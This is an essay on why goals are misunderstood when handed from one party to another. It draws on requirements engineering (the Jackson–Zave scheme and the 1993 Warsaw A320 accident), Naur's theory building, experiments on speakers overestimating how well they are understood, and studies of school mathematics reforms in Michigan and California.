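# Why goals are misunderstood when they are passed down: specifications in bureaucracies, software teams and AI systems

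## What it means to misunderstand a goal that was fully explained

When a minister gives a policy to a department, an officer gives an order to a platoon, or a customer describes a program to programmers, each has to put a goal into words, and the recipients have to work out from those words what to do. Sometimes they do competent work that is of no use because it meets a different need from the one behind the request. This is an old problem in software development, public administration and armies, and artificial intelligence researchers now meet it in systems that take instructions in ordinary language.

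John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), thinks the trouble goes deeper than the usual suspicion that the person in charge explained too little or split the job up badly. In a comment under "The Plan", a post about his research priorities dated 10 December 2021 (GreaterWrong, 2021), he wrote that in real bureaucracies "the boss can explain the whole problem to the underlings", in reasonable detail and without trying to divide it, and the underlings are still prone to misunderstand the goal, or how the boss intends to use the result, and then solve the wrong problem. He added that this happens all the time in software engineering and is one of the central challenges of the job.

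Wentworth cited no study for this. He wrote in the same discussion that his views on why organisations fail came largely from working in and around bureaucratic organisations while they were trying to grow. Such experience is decent evidence that the failure exists, but weak evidence of how common it is. "Prone to" also describes only a tendency, so one manager whose staff understood her perfectly is not a counterexample. Stronger evidence against the claim would be a finding that willing and able people who have heard a whole problem in reasonable detail nearly always go on to solve that problem.

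### The sentence and the thing wanted

A *specification* is a written or spoken statement of what someone is to build or do. A *requirement* is the effect in the world that the person asking wants this work to have. For example, a town council that wants fewer people hurt at a crossing may order a set of traffic lights. The order is the specification, and fewer injuries are the requirement. The lights can work exactly as ordered without reducing injuries.

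A *use-case* is a situation in which someone will use the result for a particular purpose. A teacher taking thirty children across at half past eight is one use-case for the crossing, and a blind man crossing alone at night is another. Lights without a sound signal work for the teacher but not for the blind man. Wentworth's claim covers mistakes about the goal and about the use-cases, and one can occur without the other. A contractor may know that the council wants fewer injuries but never have thought of anyone who cannot see the lights.

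The last of these terms is *proxy*, which means something that stands in for the real goal, such as a sentence or a measure, and can differ from it. Measures are the familiar kind. In "The Plan" itself, Wentworth remarked that testing small changes to a website will never make a company profitable if it is measuring the wrong thing, and that nobody gets to the moon by steadily improving the range of gliders. In his comment, he extended the idea to language, arguing that once someone has expressed a problem in English, the English is already a proxy for the real problem.

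Wentworth took his example from his own work, which consists largely of trying to find exact definitions for loose concepts. A researcher decides that the field needs a good formal account of "knowledge" or "abstraction". The resulting account suits the English word well enough, but it does not quite match the concept the word was meant to express, and it does not fit the use cases that first raised the question. Wentworth considered avoiding this mistake one of the central skills of conceptual research.

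The researcher in that story works alone, sets the task, understands the language and cares about the answer, yet still drifts from the intended goal towards the wording of the notes. If people can lose track of a goal when working from their own notes, handing those notes to somebody else adds another chance of losing it.

Some sentences are harmless proxies. "Please shut the window" stands in for a wish to be out of the draught, and almost any way of shutting the window stops the draught. A sentence becomes a dangerous proxy when people can satisfy it in many ways but only a few of those ways satisfy the wish. Most requests that take more than a minute to explain are like this.

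### Why it matters that nobody divided the problem

*Factoring* means dividing a problem into parts that people can solve without knowing the whole. A publisher factors a book by having one person edit the text, another draw the maps and a third compile the index. If the maps and the text spell place names differently, each person may still have done exactly what the publisher asked. The fault is in how the work was divided, because nobody was assigned to make the parts consistent.

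Wentworth's main explanation for the failures of large organisations is of this kind. He holds that there are few clean ways to split a problem and that people find it hard to discover new ones. But he was arguing about HCH, Paul Christiano's thought experiment in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who have the same help. A critic had replied that the person at the top need not split a hard question and could pass it on unaltered. Wentworth answered with the remark about the boss and the underlings. He called it less decisive for that dispute than his other points, but typical of what he thought was wrong with the whole approach.

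A manager who suspects a bad division of labour can redraw it, appoint someone to make sure the parts fit together, or give the entire job to one capable person. None of these remedies will help if one capable person had the entire job from the start and still solved the wrong problem.

The mistake is also harder to see. Badly divided work tends to have visible inconsistencies, such as clashing spellings or components that do not connect. A person who has misunderstood an undivided problem usually produces something consistent, because a single idea of the goal guided all of it. Inspecting the finished work alone does not reveal the error, which is a mismatch between the work and what somebody else wanted.

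In practice the two faults occur together. Someone who is given a large problem whole will soon divide it up, based on what they think the problem is. When a manager divides it instead, someone still has to understand the smaller goal in each part. Careful factoring therefore does not remove the risk that Wentworth described, and it creates more occasions for it.

### One request in five stages

A goal that one person hands to another passes through five stages, and it can go astray at each of them.

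1. **The goal in the head.** What the person asking wants to bring about, including a good deal that they have never had reason to put into words.
2. **The words.** The specification, with whatever explanation comes with it.
3. **The listener's understanding.** The idea of the goal that the listener forms from the words and from what they knew already.
4. **The work.** What the listener makes, including every choice that the words left open.
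5. **The check.** The comparison that someone makes before accepting the work.

Suppose the director of a small charity wants to thank the people who gave money last year. She imagines each household opening one letter, signed by her, with the right name at the top. It has not occurred to her that a widow might open a letter addressed to her late husband, although she would rule that out at once if anyone raised it. The goal in her head therefore includes things she would say only if somebody asked.

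Suppose a manager asks her assistant for a spreadsheet of last year's donors and carefully explains what she wants. She means the calendar year, not the financial year. Gifts by cheque count as well as gifts through the website. She wants names, postal addresses and amounts, by Friday. She doesn't mention that the list is for sending letters to the donors, because that seems to her too obvious to need saying.

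The assistant understands all of this. The last donor list he made was for the charity's auditors, who wanted to match every gift with an entry in the bank statement, and he assumes the new list is the same kind. He doesn't feel that he is guessing, because the auditors' list makes the request seem clear to him.

As he does the work, he runs into questions that the director's instructions did not settle. A married couple gave from two separate accounts, so he enters them on two rows. He keeps several donors who have since died and a handful who have asked the charity not to contact them again, because they all gave. For an auditor, every one of these decisions would be right, and leaving out any of these people would be a serious mistake.

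Carrying out instructions normally involves decisions of this kind. Wentworth observed that in every bureaucracy he had worked in or around, people low in the hierarchy had a great deal of freedom in practice, because no superior can give orders that cover every odd situation in advance. He compared them to judges, who must apply a statute to cases that the legislature never considered. The assistant also has to use his judgement, and he uses it well but for the wrong purpose.

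On Friday he adds up the column of amounts, and the total matches the bank statement to the penny. The director opens the file, recognises some names, sees the columns she asked for, and thanks him. Both have now checked the list against the specification, which it meets, because it contains everyone who gave money last year and no one else. Nothing tests whether it meets the requirement until a volunteer has printed and posted the letters and they arrive. The following week the widow telephones, a couple ask why they have received two identical letters, and a man who had asked for no further contact complains.

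It would be hard to blame this failure on one stage. The damage occurred only because the director didn't mention the letters and the assistant filled the gap from his memory of the auditors, so both contributed.

A sceptic could fairly object that this example misses Wentworth's point, because a director who keeps the purpose to herself has not explained the whole problem. So suppose she does tell the assistant that the list is for thank-you letters. He may still deliver the same file if he believes that the letters will go through the printing firm that handles the newsletter, and that the firm removes duplicates and people who have died or opted out. In fact, the volunteer will print straight from the spreadsheet. The assistant now understands the goal but is wrong about the use-case. The director could prevent this mistake with one more sentence, but to know which sentence to add, she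 would have to know what he believes about the printing firm.

### Four failures that look the same

A director who found that spreadsheet on her desk could explain it in other ways that involve no misunderstanding, and she would need a different remedy for each.

The assistant may not have shared her goal. He may have known that some of the letters were for donors who had died and not bothered to take those letters out. Managers often favor this explanation and propose better incentives as the cure. Wentworth granted that incentives are a limiting factor, but he thought that most people in bureaucracies mean well, and that shared good intentions would not be enough to fix bureaucracies.

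He may also have been unable to do it. If the charity keeps no record of deaths, he could have understood the director completely and still handed over a list with dead people on it. Inability is not always distinct from misunderstanding, since a more experienced assistant might have thought of the dead donors unprompted. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened if the director had said, on the first day, "leave out anyone who has died". An assistant who had misunderstood would have done it in an hour, one without the records would have explained that he could not, and one who did not care would already have known that the director wanted this.

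She may have changed her mind. Perhaps she wanted a list for the auditors on Monday and thought of writing to the donors only on Thursday. In that case, the assistant understood her correctly. This is the hardest of the four to rule out from the outside, because people often discover what they wanted by looking at what they got. A director who says "that isn't what I meant" may be reporting an intention she held all week or one she formed on opening the file, and she may not be able to tell which. It would settle the matter if she had written down on Monday what she planned to do with the list, but few people do this.

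Finally, the director may have given her assistant the wrong goal. Suppose the charity's board had asked her to thank the volunteers, but she misheard and said "donors" when she gave him the task. The assistant understood her exactly, so if anyone misunderstood a goal, it was the director, when the board spoke to her.

That last case is easy to recognise when the words are false, but much harder when they are true and leave something out, as the director's were in the original example. Taken literally, "fully explained" would make Wentworth's claim impossible, because no explanation lists everything that bears on a goal. A critic could respond to any failure by pointing to the sentence that would have prevented it and concluding that the explanation was not full. Wentworth's own wording was more modest and referred to explaining the whole problem in "a reasonable amount of detail". The natural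 standard is the one that speakers and listeners use, under which an explanation is full when it covers the entire task and neither side sees anything missing at the time. The director's ten minutes with her assistant met that standard, and if a colleague had asked her as she left whether she had omitted anything, she would have said no.

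## What the person explaining leaves out

An explanation can be very detailed and still leave out the one fact that matters. An architect's drawing may give the position of every socket in a kitchen to the millimetre without indicating that the owner uses a wheelchair. More detail about the sockets would not reveal this. Judging whether an explanation is complete therefore requires a standard other than the amount of detail. Two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, developed one in the 1990s.

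### What has to be true besides the instructions

As Zave recounts, the two of them started from ideas that Jackson had turned over for many years, and the work matured into a paper called "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Their scheme has three parts. R is the requirement, S is the specification, and K is the set of *domain assumptions*, the beliefs about the world that must be true for work that meets the specification to meet the requirement. The three should stand in this relation:

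K, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that anyone who accepts the statements on its left can deduce the statement on its right. In *The meaning of requirements*, Michael Jackson (1997) uses E, for environment, in place of the joint paper's K. He requires R to follow from the other two "with no further knowledge of the environment". If readers must supply a fact of their own to get from the instructions to the result, somebody has left that fact out of K.

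Jackson also wants writers to keep wishes apart from facts. The sentence "the lift stops level with the floor" could describe something the programmers must bring about, or something the machinery already does and they can rely on. A listener who guesses wrong will either do needless work or leave out the essential part.

In Jackson's lift example, the customer wants the car to come to the floor where someone has pressed the button. The control program can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson lists the facts that connect the motor and sensors to the car's position, including that the sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that a rising car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. Given those facts, the specification can be as short as "when the sensor comes on, switch the motor off". The car then stops 8.25 − 8 = 0.25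 inches below the floor, and the passenger can step out.

Now suppose the brake wears and the car travels 12 inches after the motor stops. The program still cuts the motor when S requires, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor and somebody trips. An engineer who tests the program against S will find nothing wrong. The argument from K and S to R is still valid, but K is now false. R may still hold by luck when K is false, which can let a false assumption go unnoticed for a long time.

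Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) teach this scheme to software students at the University of Waterloo and add a second test in their slides, *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis*. They ask students to check that the assumptions and the specification do not contradict each other, since anything can be deduced from contradictory premises. If R does not follow, the students can strengthen the specification, add assumptions and prove them, or go back to the customer and weaken the requirement.

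These remedies all depend on somebody noticing that the deduction fails. Someone who unknowingly holds the missing assumption will not notice, because the deduction seems valid to them. The charity's assistant was in this position when he believed that a printing firm would remove dead donors from his list.

### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the pilots and one passenger died. Software engineers use the accident to teach what happens when K is false, and the usual version concerns reverse thrust, in which the engines push against the direction of travel to slow an aircraft on the ground. Reverse thrust in flight is dangerous, so designers lock it until the aircraft has landed. The Waterloo slides set the problem out in four statements:

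- **R:** The pilot can use reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- **S:** The pilot can use reverse thrust if and only if the system detects pulses from the wheels.
- **First assumption:** The sensor produces pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- **Second assumption:** The wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

If pulses occur exactly when the wheels are turning, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, then software that meets S also satisfies R. In this version of the story, rain made the second assumption false. The tyres slid over a film of water (aquaplaning), so the wheels did not turn even though the aircraft was moving fast along the runway. The software withheld reverse thrust, as S required.

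Daniel Jackson tells the story this way in *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) and credits the view of requirements behind it to Michael Jackson. He suggests that if the engineers had stated the critical property as being on the ground, instead of receiving wheel pulses, they might have examined more closely the belief that the two were equivalent. He also warns that his account is simplified.

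This account simplifies the accident in a way that changes the technical lesson. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the thrust reversers depended on weight, not on the wheels turning. The computers would release them only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs had compressed, and compressing each one took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The other two braking devices had their own conditions.

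| Device | What the computers checked | When it worked, counted from the first touch |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs | Began to move after 12 seconds, full power after 14 |
| Ground spoilers (panels on the wings) | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs, or wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots | Fully out after 11 seconds |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main legs turning faster than 80 per cent of a reference speed | Began after about 13 seconds |

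The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and came in faster than normal with the aircraft banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight. The left landing gear did not bear enough load to register until nine seconds later, 755 metres further along the runway. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots.

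The first assumption to fail was therefore that an aircraft has landed if and only if its weight has compressed both main shock absorbers. A lightly loaded leg kept the reversers shut. The textbook version is right that a wet runway can break the link between turning wheels and being on the ground, since a tyre that slides on water is slow to spin, but only two of the three devices could respond to wheel speed. The commission thought that aquaplaning probably affected the aircraft from the start of its roll, and the brakes took about four seconds to begin working even after the left leg had registered.

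The commission gave the crew's decisions, rather than the computers, as the cause of the accident. The crew landed too fast and too far down the runway, with a tailwind of about 18 knots when the limit was 10, and they could still have climbed away and tried again. The commission listed the design among the influences on the crew because it limited their use of the brakes and gave them no way to override the lock. It also asked the manufacturer to look into an emergency override. The accident shows how a system can obey a specification when the world does not match K, but it is poor evidence that such a mismatch is enough on its own to cause a crash.

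### Knowledge that did not travel with the documents

The designers of the A320 could have written their assumption in one line, but other knowledge is harder to write down. *Tacit knowledge* is what a person knows and uses but has not put into words. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argued that the most important part of any large program is tacit knowledge. He saw the main product of programming as a "theory" in the programmers' heads, with the program text and its documentation as by-products.

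Naur, a Danish computer scientist, took his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of something can do it well, and can also explain it, defend it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece deals with, which parts the program ignores, and why each piece is as it is. When somebody wants a change, these programmers can see which of the program's existing abilities it resembles, and build on that.

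Naur considers seeing such resemblances most important, and he uses Newton's mechanics to explain why. To have the theory, a student who can recite that force equals mass times acceleration must also recognise a swinging pendulum and an orbiting planet as cases of it, and then recognise further cases that no teacher has pointed out. Naur holds that people cannot reduce this recognition to a list of criteria, just as they cannot write down criteria for recognising a face or the taste of a wine.

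His main case concerns a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run. One team, which he calls group A, had built a compiler that worked very well. Group B had to build one for a slightly extended version of the same language and a different computer. It decided to start from group A's work, and received the annotated program text, much written discussion of the design, and a contract for personal advice.

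Group B then sent group A its proposals for handling the extensions. In several major cases, the proposals made no use of facilities already built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in its documentation. Group B instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity and power. Members of group A saw the problem at once and proposed simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

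With that help, group B finished its compiler. Other programmers in the same organisation then took it over without guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur gives a second case, a system of some 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked with it for years. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated program text, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but regularly ran into difficulties that the installers easily resolved.

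These are reports of experience, some Naur's own and some passed on to him by others, and they lack comparison groups. Group B may have read the documentation carelessly, and ten years of changes might have spoiled the compiler even with group A in charge. Group B also misunderstood how to extend the design, not what the compiler was for, so the case resembles Wentworth's misunderstood goals but is not an example of them. Still, group B was highly motivated, by Naur's account, and had the relevant pages, so the case is evidence against the idea that willing people with full documentation will learn from it what its writers know.

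Naur's cases do not fully support his conclusion that the theory of a program cannot conceivably be expressed and that rebuilding it from documents alone is strictly impossible. Members of group A easily put their corrections into words once they had seen group B's proposals. Much of what they knew was tacit only in the sense that they had not yet had a reason to say it. The stronger claim, that some of it could not be put into words at all, rests on Naur's argument about resemblance, which a compiler project cannot settle.

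### Why the speaker does not notice the gap

The missing knowledge is often easy to state, yet people don't notice as they speak that they have left it out. An experiment in Elizabeth Newton's 1990 Stanford doctoral dissertation, *The Rocky Road from Actions to Intentions*, suggests why. Some participants chose well-known songs from a list of 25 and tapped the rhythms on a table for others to name. The tappers predicted that listeners would name 50 per cent of the songs. Listeners named three out of 120, or 2.5 per cent.

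Someone tapping out a song hears the melody in her head and cannot easily hear the taps without it, while the listener hears only a series of knocks. A manager explaining a task is in a similar position. Because she knows the task's purpose, she mentally fills in what her sentences leave out as she says them.

Newton's study is a poor guide to the size of the gap in offices, because tapping removes a song's pitch, which is most of what people use to recognise it, while ordinary speech loses far less. The study is also an unpublished dissertation that most people know from retellings.

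Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly (2002), in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, tested the same tendency with spoken sentences that had two meanings, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun". They told each speaker which meaning to convey. The speaker said the sentence to a listener, who picked one of the meanings, and the speaker judged whether the listener had understood. Speakers thought they had been understood 72 per cent of the time, but listeners picked the intended meaning 61 per cent of the time.

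The errors behind that average were one-sided. Speakers believed they had been understood in 46 per cent of the cases where the listener had picked the wrong meaning, but suspected a misunderstanding in only 12 per cent of the cases where the listener had picked the right one.

Keysar and Henly also tested people who overheard the sentences and knew which meaning the speaker intended. These overhearers did not consistently overestimate how well the speaker had conveyed it. Knowing the intended meaning was therefore not enough to produce the error, which complicates the usual reading of Newton's result, that anyone who knows the answer will think it obvious. Keysar and Henly concluded that speakers overestimate how much their own efforts, such as stressing a word, make the meaning clear. A colleague who knows what the director wants might therefore judge the clarity of her instructions better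 than she does.

The speakers in the experiment could not rephrase their sentences, the listeners could not ask questions, and the researchers had picked the sentences because they were ambiguous. People talking at work can rephrase and ask questions, which lets them clear up much of the misunderstanding. They also usually know each other, but that may not help. *The Closeness-Communication Bias* (Kenneth Savitsky, Boaz Keysar and colleagues, 2011), which also used ambiguous phrases, found that people overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with a stranger. Writing does not remove the problem either. *Egocentrism Over E-Mail* (Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues, 2005) found that people overrated how well their emails conveyed tone, such as sarcasm.

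All these experiments measure confidence about a message whose intended meaning the researchers had fixed in advance. They make it less surprising that a manager who leaves out an assumption feels she has left out nothing, but they don't measure how often managers leave assumptions out.

### What writing more can and cannot do

A manager who accepts all this, but does not know which sentence is missing, may try to make up for it with volume.

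Every added page takes time to read and leaves the reader with less attention for the others. Group B had a long discussion of the facilities it overlooked. Daniel Jackson complains of something similar in software certification, where standards meant to enforce good practice have produced "voluminous documentation of questionable value". A reader of a long text has to decide which parts matter for the job, and deciding well takes some of the understanding that the text was supposed to provide.

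The Warsaw accident also involved a gap in the written instructions. Lufthansa's manual was long and careful, but it lacked a number the crew needed. It allowed crews to add up to 20 knots in windshear if the landing distance permitted, and it noted that excessive speed at touchdown could lengthen the roll by about 25 per cent. But the Main Commission found that it gave no method for working out the landing distance at the higher speed, although it gave corrections for much less important factors, such as ice on the aircraft and automatic landing. The crew followed only one of the manual's recommendations for bad weather, which was to add speed. The commission did not blame the manual's length for this.

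Even a patient writer would struggle to cover every situation individually, because twenty circumstances that may each be present or absent can combine in 2²⁰ ways, which is more than a million. General rules can each cover many combinations, but Michael Jackson points out that there is no limit to the considerations that may bear on a statement about the world, so any general statement may have an unlimited number of exceptions. In a later article on checking software by proof, he calls the attempt to capture the everyday world in formal terms "inevitably imperfect".

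Part of the difficulty is that ordinary words have doubtful cases. Jackson asks whether a flight that the airline has cancelled is still a flight, and whether one flight can consist of two legs on different planes. Nobody needs to know until a rule about refunds or crew hours depends on the answer. "Landed" has doubtful cases too. For several seconds at Warsaw, the aircraft had its right wheels on the runway while its wings still held up much of its weight. The pilots thought they were down and wanted to brake, but the computers, which relied on the load on the left leg, did not register a landing. A longer definition would still have had doubtful cases, though different ones.

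Naur, following Ryle, also argues that applying a rule well can't always require a further rule, because people could apply that rule badly too and would need another, and so on without end. At some point the reader has to judge, without a rule, that this is the kind of case the writer had in mind. Wentworth makes the same point in comparing junior officials with judges.

Precision is still possible in some settings. Jackson notes that people may disagree about whether one car hit another, but nobody doubts whether a typist hit a particular key, because engineers built the keyboard to remove the doubt. Written instructions can settle almost everything about a task that stays within a small environment designed this way, but most goals that one person hands to another concern the world outside such environments.

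Jackson recommends that developers write down what they believe about the world, separately from what they want, and review it with people who know the field. If a page says "the aircraft has landed if and only if both main shock absorbers have compressed", an experienced pilot can point out that this is wrong. Ten more pages on how the reversers work would not give the pilot that chance. However, this method only helps with assumptions that somebody has thought to write down. Group A did not know which parts of its design group B had failed to grasp until it saw what group B proposed to build.

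## How the listener turns a new goal into a familiar one

Naur's group B overlooked facilities that its documentation described at length, so not every misunderstanding comes from something left unsaid. Listeners use what they already know to understand an explanation, and this can keep them from noticing what is new in it.

Some of the closest studies of this problem come from American schools. *Policy implementation and cognition* (Spillane, Reiser and Reimer, 2002) proposes a general account of how local officials and teachers understand a policy from above. It uses the term *sense-making* for the way people draw on their own experience, knowledge and beliefs to work out what a policy requires of them.

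A listener who meets an unfamiliar idea looks for a familiar one that resembles it. Superficial resemblances are the easiest to see, such as whether a sum is presented as a story or whether the pupils have blocks on their desks. The purpose of the story or the blocks is harder to see, and a listener who has already found a good match has little reason to keep looking. He concludes that the new idea is an old one, perhaps under another name. He therefore believes that he already does what the policy requires, or nearly so, and needs to make only a few additions.

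In a review of James Spillane's book *Standards Deviation*, Edlefson (2004) gives the example of a curriculum director who read new mathematics standards and decided that they were about the same story problems that schools had always set. He had no objection to the standards, but he put them in a category he already had.

This habit usually serves people well, because most new instructions are variations on old ones, and Naur thought good programmers depend on it. It fails when a new instruction resembles an old one only superficially, as with the charity assistant's two lists of donors.

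### Nine school districts in Michigan

Spillane's main evidence comes from Michigan, where he and his colleagues followed the introduction of new standards for mathematics and science teaching from 1992 to 1996. They studied nine school districts. In *Standards Deviation*, a policy brief based on the book, Spillane lists these as three mid-sized cities, two suburbs and four rural areas. The researchers picked five of the nine for their reputation for innovative teaching. They held 165 interviews with the people who made the districts' teaching policy, most of whom were curriculum specialists, not superintendents or school board members.

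The districts had good reason to pay attention, because the state would not accredit a school unless at least 65 per cent of its pupils scored "satisfactory" on the state tests. All nine districts responded, and the standards mostly affected which topics schools taught and in what order. But the state also wanted more demanding content and pupils who understood how people investigate a question, and only three districts pursued those aims. Spillane (2000), in *Cognition and policy implementation*, found that district leaders mostly understood the mathematics reform in terms of its forms and paid much less attention to how those forms were meant to help pupils understand mathematics.

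The researchers also wanted to know what had reached the classroom, so in autumn 1995 they surveyed the districts' third- and fourth-grade teachers and their seventh- and eighth-grade mathematics and science teachers, and 62 per cent replied. They then observed and interviewed 25 teachers who said they had changed their teaching to fit the reform. Spillane and Zeuli (1999), in *Reform and teaching*, report that these teachers also said they knew and agreed with the state or national mathematics standards. Their classrooms were therefore the ones where the reform was most likely to have taken hold.

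Spillane reports in *Improving Teacher Practice* that all 25 teachers put more emphasis on solving problems, tried to connect mathematics with the real world, and used new textbooks and *manipulatives*, objects such as blocks or beans that children handle to represent numbers. But the reformers mainly wanted lessons to centre on the ideas behind a procedure and not just on carrying it out. Only four teachers had changed this core of their teaching extensively.

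Two problems from these classrooms show the difference. In the first, a girl called Jessie says that 3/4 and 5/6 are the same size because each has one piece missing. Pupils have to say whether they agree and explain why with pictures. Jessie is wrong because one missing piece is a quarter of the whole and the other is only a sixth, so 5/6 is larger. To answer, a child has to see that a fraction is always a fraction of some whole.

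The second problem concerns a diner that gives customers a free lunch after every eight they buy. A customer ate there 45 times last year, and pupils have to work out how many of those lunches were free. Spillane treats this as an exercise in long division, but pupils also have to notice that eight paid lunches and one free one make a cycle of nine, so the answer is 45 ÷ 9 = 5. A pupil who misses this and divides by eight gets 5 with a remainder of 5, and also answers five. A teacher who checks only the answer therefore can't tell which pupils understood the question.

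Both teachers told the researchers that they were carrying out the reform. Each had set a word problem rather than a bare calculation, so both lessons fit the same description on the surface. In the four classrooms with extensive changes, teachers pressed pupils to make conjectures and defend their answers. Another ten teachers set tasks about mathematical ideas but changed the core of their teaching less. In the remaining eleven classrooms, the tasks looked new, but pupils still computed right answers by following set steps.

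These figures show that teachers can sincerely say they know a policy, agree with it and follow it while doing very different things. We can't infer from them that 4 in 25 Michigan teachers understood the reform, because the researchers studied only 25 teachers and picked ones who said they had changed.

### Mrs. Oublier's beans

David Cohen, another education researcher, had found an extreme case in California a few years earlier. In *A Revolution in One Classroom* (1990), he describes a teacher of seven- and eight-year-olds whom he calls Mrs. Oublier. She had begun her career using worksheets and memorised facts, but after a summer workshop she believed she had transformed her mathematics teaching. California officials had called for such a change in their 1985 curriculum framework, asking teachers to replace mechanical drill with understanding and to have pupils discuss how they reached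 their answers.

Cohen describes Mrs. Oublier's lessons at length in a version of the essay that the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 1991) printed in its magazine. In one lesson, the children counted in sixes instead of tens. They had dried beans, small cups, and a board with a white half and a blue half. Each time Mrs. Oublier clapped, they put a bean on the white half. When they had six, they tipped the beans into a cup and moved the cup to the blue half. They called a group of six a "cat's eye", so "zero cat's eye and two" meant two, and "five cat's eyes and five" meant 5 × 6 + 5, or 35.

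Grouping six loose beans into a cup is a clever way to let children discover why people carry a one when they add, because ten ones become one ten in the same way. To take away more beans than are loose, they have to open a cup. But Mrs. Oublier led every step as a chant, half a beat ahead of the class. When the children had counted back to five cups and no loose beans, she asked what to do next. A girl said to take a cup back to the white side. Mrs. Oublier approved the answer, clapped, and moved on without asking why. If a child was not touching the beans, she walked over and moved the child's hands.

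She told Cohen afterwards that handling the materials helped the children understand addition and subtraction. She had taken this idea from *Math Their Way*, a popular teaching guide whose author held that real objects convey mathematical ideas that written numbers cannot. The guide let her wholeheartedly embrace "teaching for understanding" while still seeing mathematics as a fixed body of right answers. She had begun to do well at mathematics only in college, when she stopped asking why.

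The teacher Cohen observed had put the desks in groups of four or five, as the framework recommended, so that children could explain their ideas to one another. In the lessons he watched, the children never talked to one another about mathematics as part of the class's work, and to keep order she discouraged them from talking. She wrote correct number sentences on the board, passed over incorrect ones, and asked nobody to explain either. When Cohen asked in spring 1989 where her teaching stood, she thought the revolution in it was complete.

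Cohen took the teacher seriously, though she would be easy to ridicule. He thought her classes were probably much better than her old ones and found it plausible that the children understood more. He also argued that teachers learning a new practice have only their old one to build on, so a mixture of the two may be a necessary stage. A visitor three years later might have found the children debating their work with the beans.

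The case has a larger weakness as evidence for Wentworth's claim, because Mrs. Oublier was not sure she had ever read the framework. She knew that her principal had a copy, and she had attended a publisher's workshop on a textbook written with it in mind. State officials had more or less told her to teach for understanding but had done little to explain what they meant. Her case clearly shows how someone can absorb a new goal into an old practice, but not that she would have done so after a full explanation. The Michigan teachers come closer to that condition, because they said they were familiar with the standards.

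### Did they understand and decline?

Economists and political scientists have a simpler explanation for why policies fail as they are passed down. In *principal-agent theory*, a principal wants a job done and an agent does it. The agent has their own interests and knows more about the work than the principal can observe. An agent who finds a policy a nuisance can understand it perfectly and quietly not carry it out.

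Teachers have good reasons to behave this way, many of which Cohen gave in another essay. Labaree (2024), in *David Cohen — Teaching Practice*, summarises Cohen's argument that ambitious teaching is risky for the teacher. Teachers depend on their pupils' cooperation, and pupils who have to reason aloud may resist. Pupils and parents tend to favour traditional lessons, and the benefits of better teaching are hard to see. A sensible teacher who fully understood the reform might therefore order the new textbooks, put out the blocks and teach as before. An inspector could see the blocks from the classroom door but would have to watch several lessons to find out whether the children were learning to reason.

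This account predicts the Michigan findings, in which the visible parts of the reform were widespread and the hidden part was rare. It can also explain why teachers said they supported the reform, because saying so was easy. Spillane reports that none of the 25 teachers showed any sign of ignoring or resisting it, but he had selected people who said they had changed, so he was unlikely to have included open resisters. Neither finding distinguishes between the two explanations.

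A third possibility is honest disagreement. *The Politics of District Instructional Policy Formation* (Trujillo, 2012) draws on Spillane's own earlier work to argue that people in the same district can hold conflicting philosophies of education, and that this undercuts the district's response to state policy. A curriculum director who believes that children need to be fluent in arithmetic before they can discuss fractions may understand the standards but think they are wrong.

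Some teachers did refuse. One of the four who had changed extensively, whom Spillane calls Ms. Yarrow, said that colleagues in her school flatly turned down her ideas, called her a rookie, and told her that they had tried all this 15 years before and somebody had just renamed it. Their refusal rested on the same judgement that misled the curriculum director, that the new idea was an old one. If they were wrong, better incentives might have made them willing without making them any more likely to do what the reformers wanted.

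The details of Mrs. Oublier's lessons are better evidence against the idea that she understood the new goal and declined to pursue it. She once asked her class to estimate how many large paper clips would span one edge of her desk. Two children stood beside it holding the clips, but most of the others could see neither the clips nor that edge. Their guesses ranged from about a third of the right number to about three times it, and she accepted them all as reasonable. Cohen points out that she had plenty of clips and could have passed some round, or asked the children to estimate the length of their own desks. Either change would have given the children something to reason with and taken her almost no effort, so a wish to save effort or avoid risk doesn't explain why she made neither.

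She also taught this way in front of a researcher, and when he asked about the lesson afterwards, she didn't seem to think anything was wrong. An agent who knew what the principal wanted and was only pretending to supply it would presumably stage the right kind of lesson for a visitor. Cohen suspected that she didn't know enough mathematics to set the problem up well, which would make this partly a case of inability. But people who know they can't do something usually notice the difficulty, and she thought the lesson had gone well.

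The strongest evidence of this kind from Michigan is that districts responded very differently to the same state tests and accreditation rules. Those shared incentives cannot explain the variation, but local motives might, since a district whose leaders cared more about mathematics could have both worked harder and understood more. Spillane thinks will and understanding are hard to separate anyway, because it is "very difficult to desire to practice in a way one cannot imagine".

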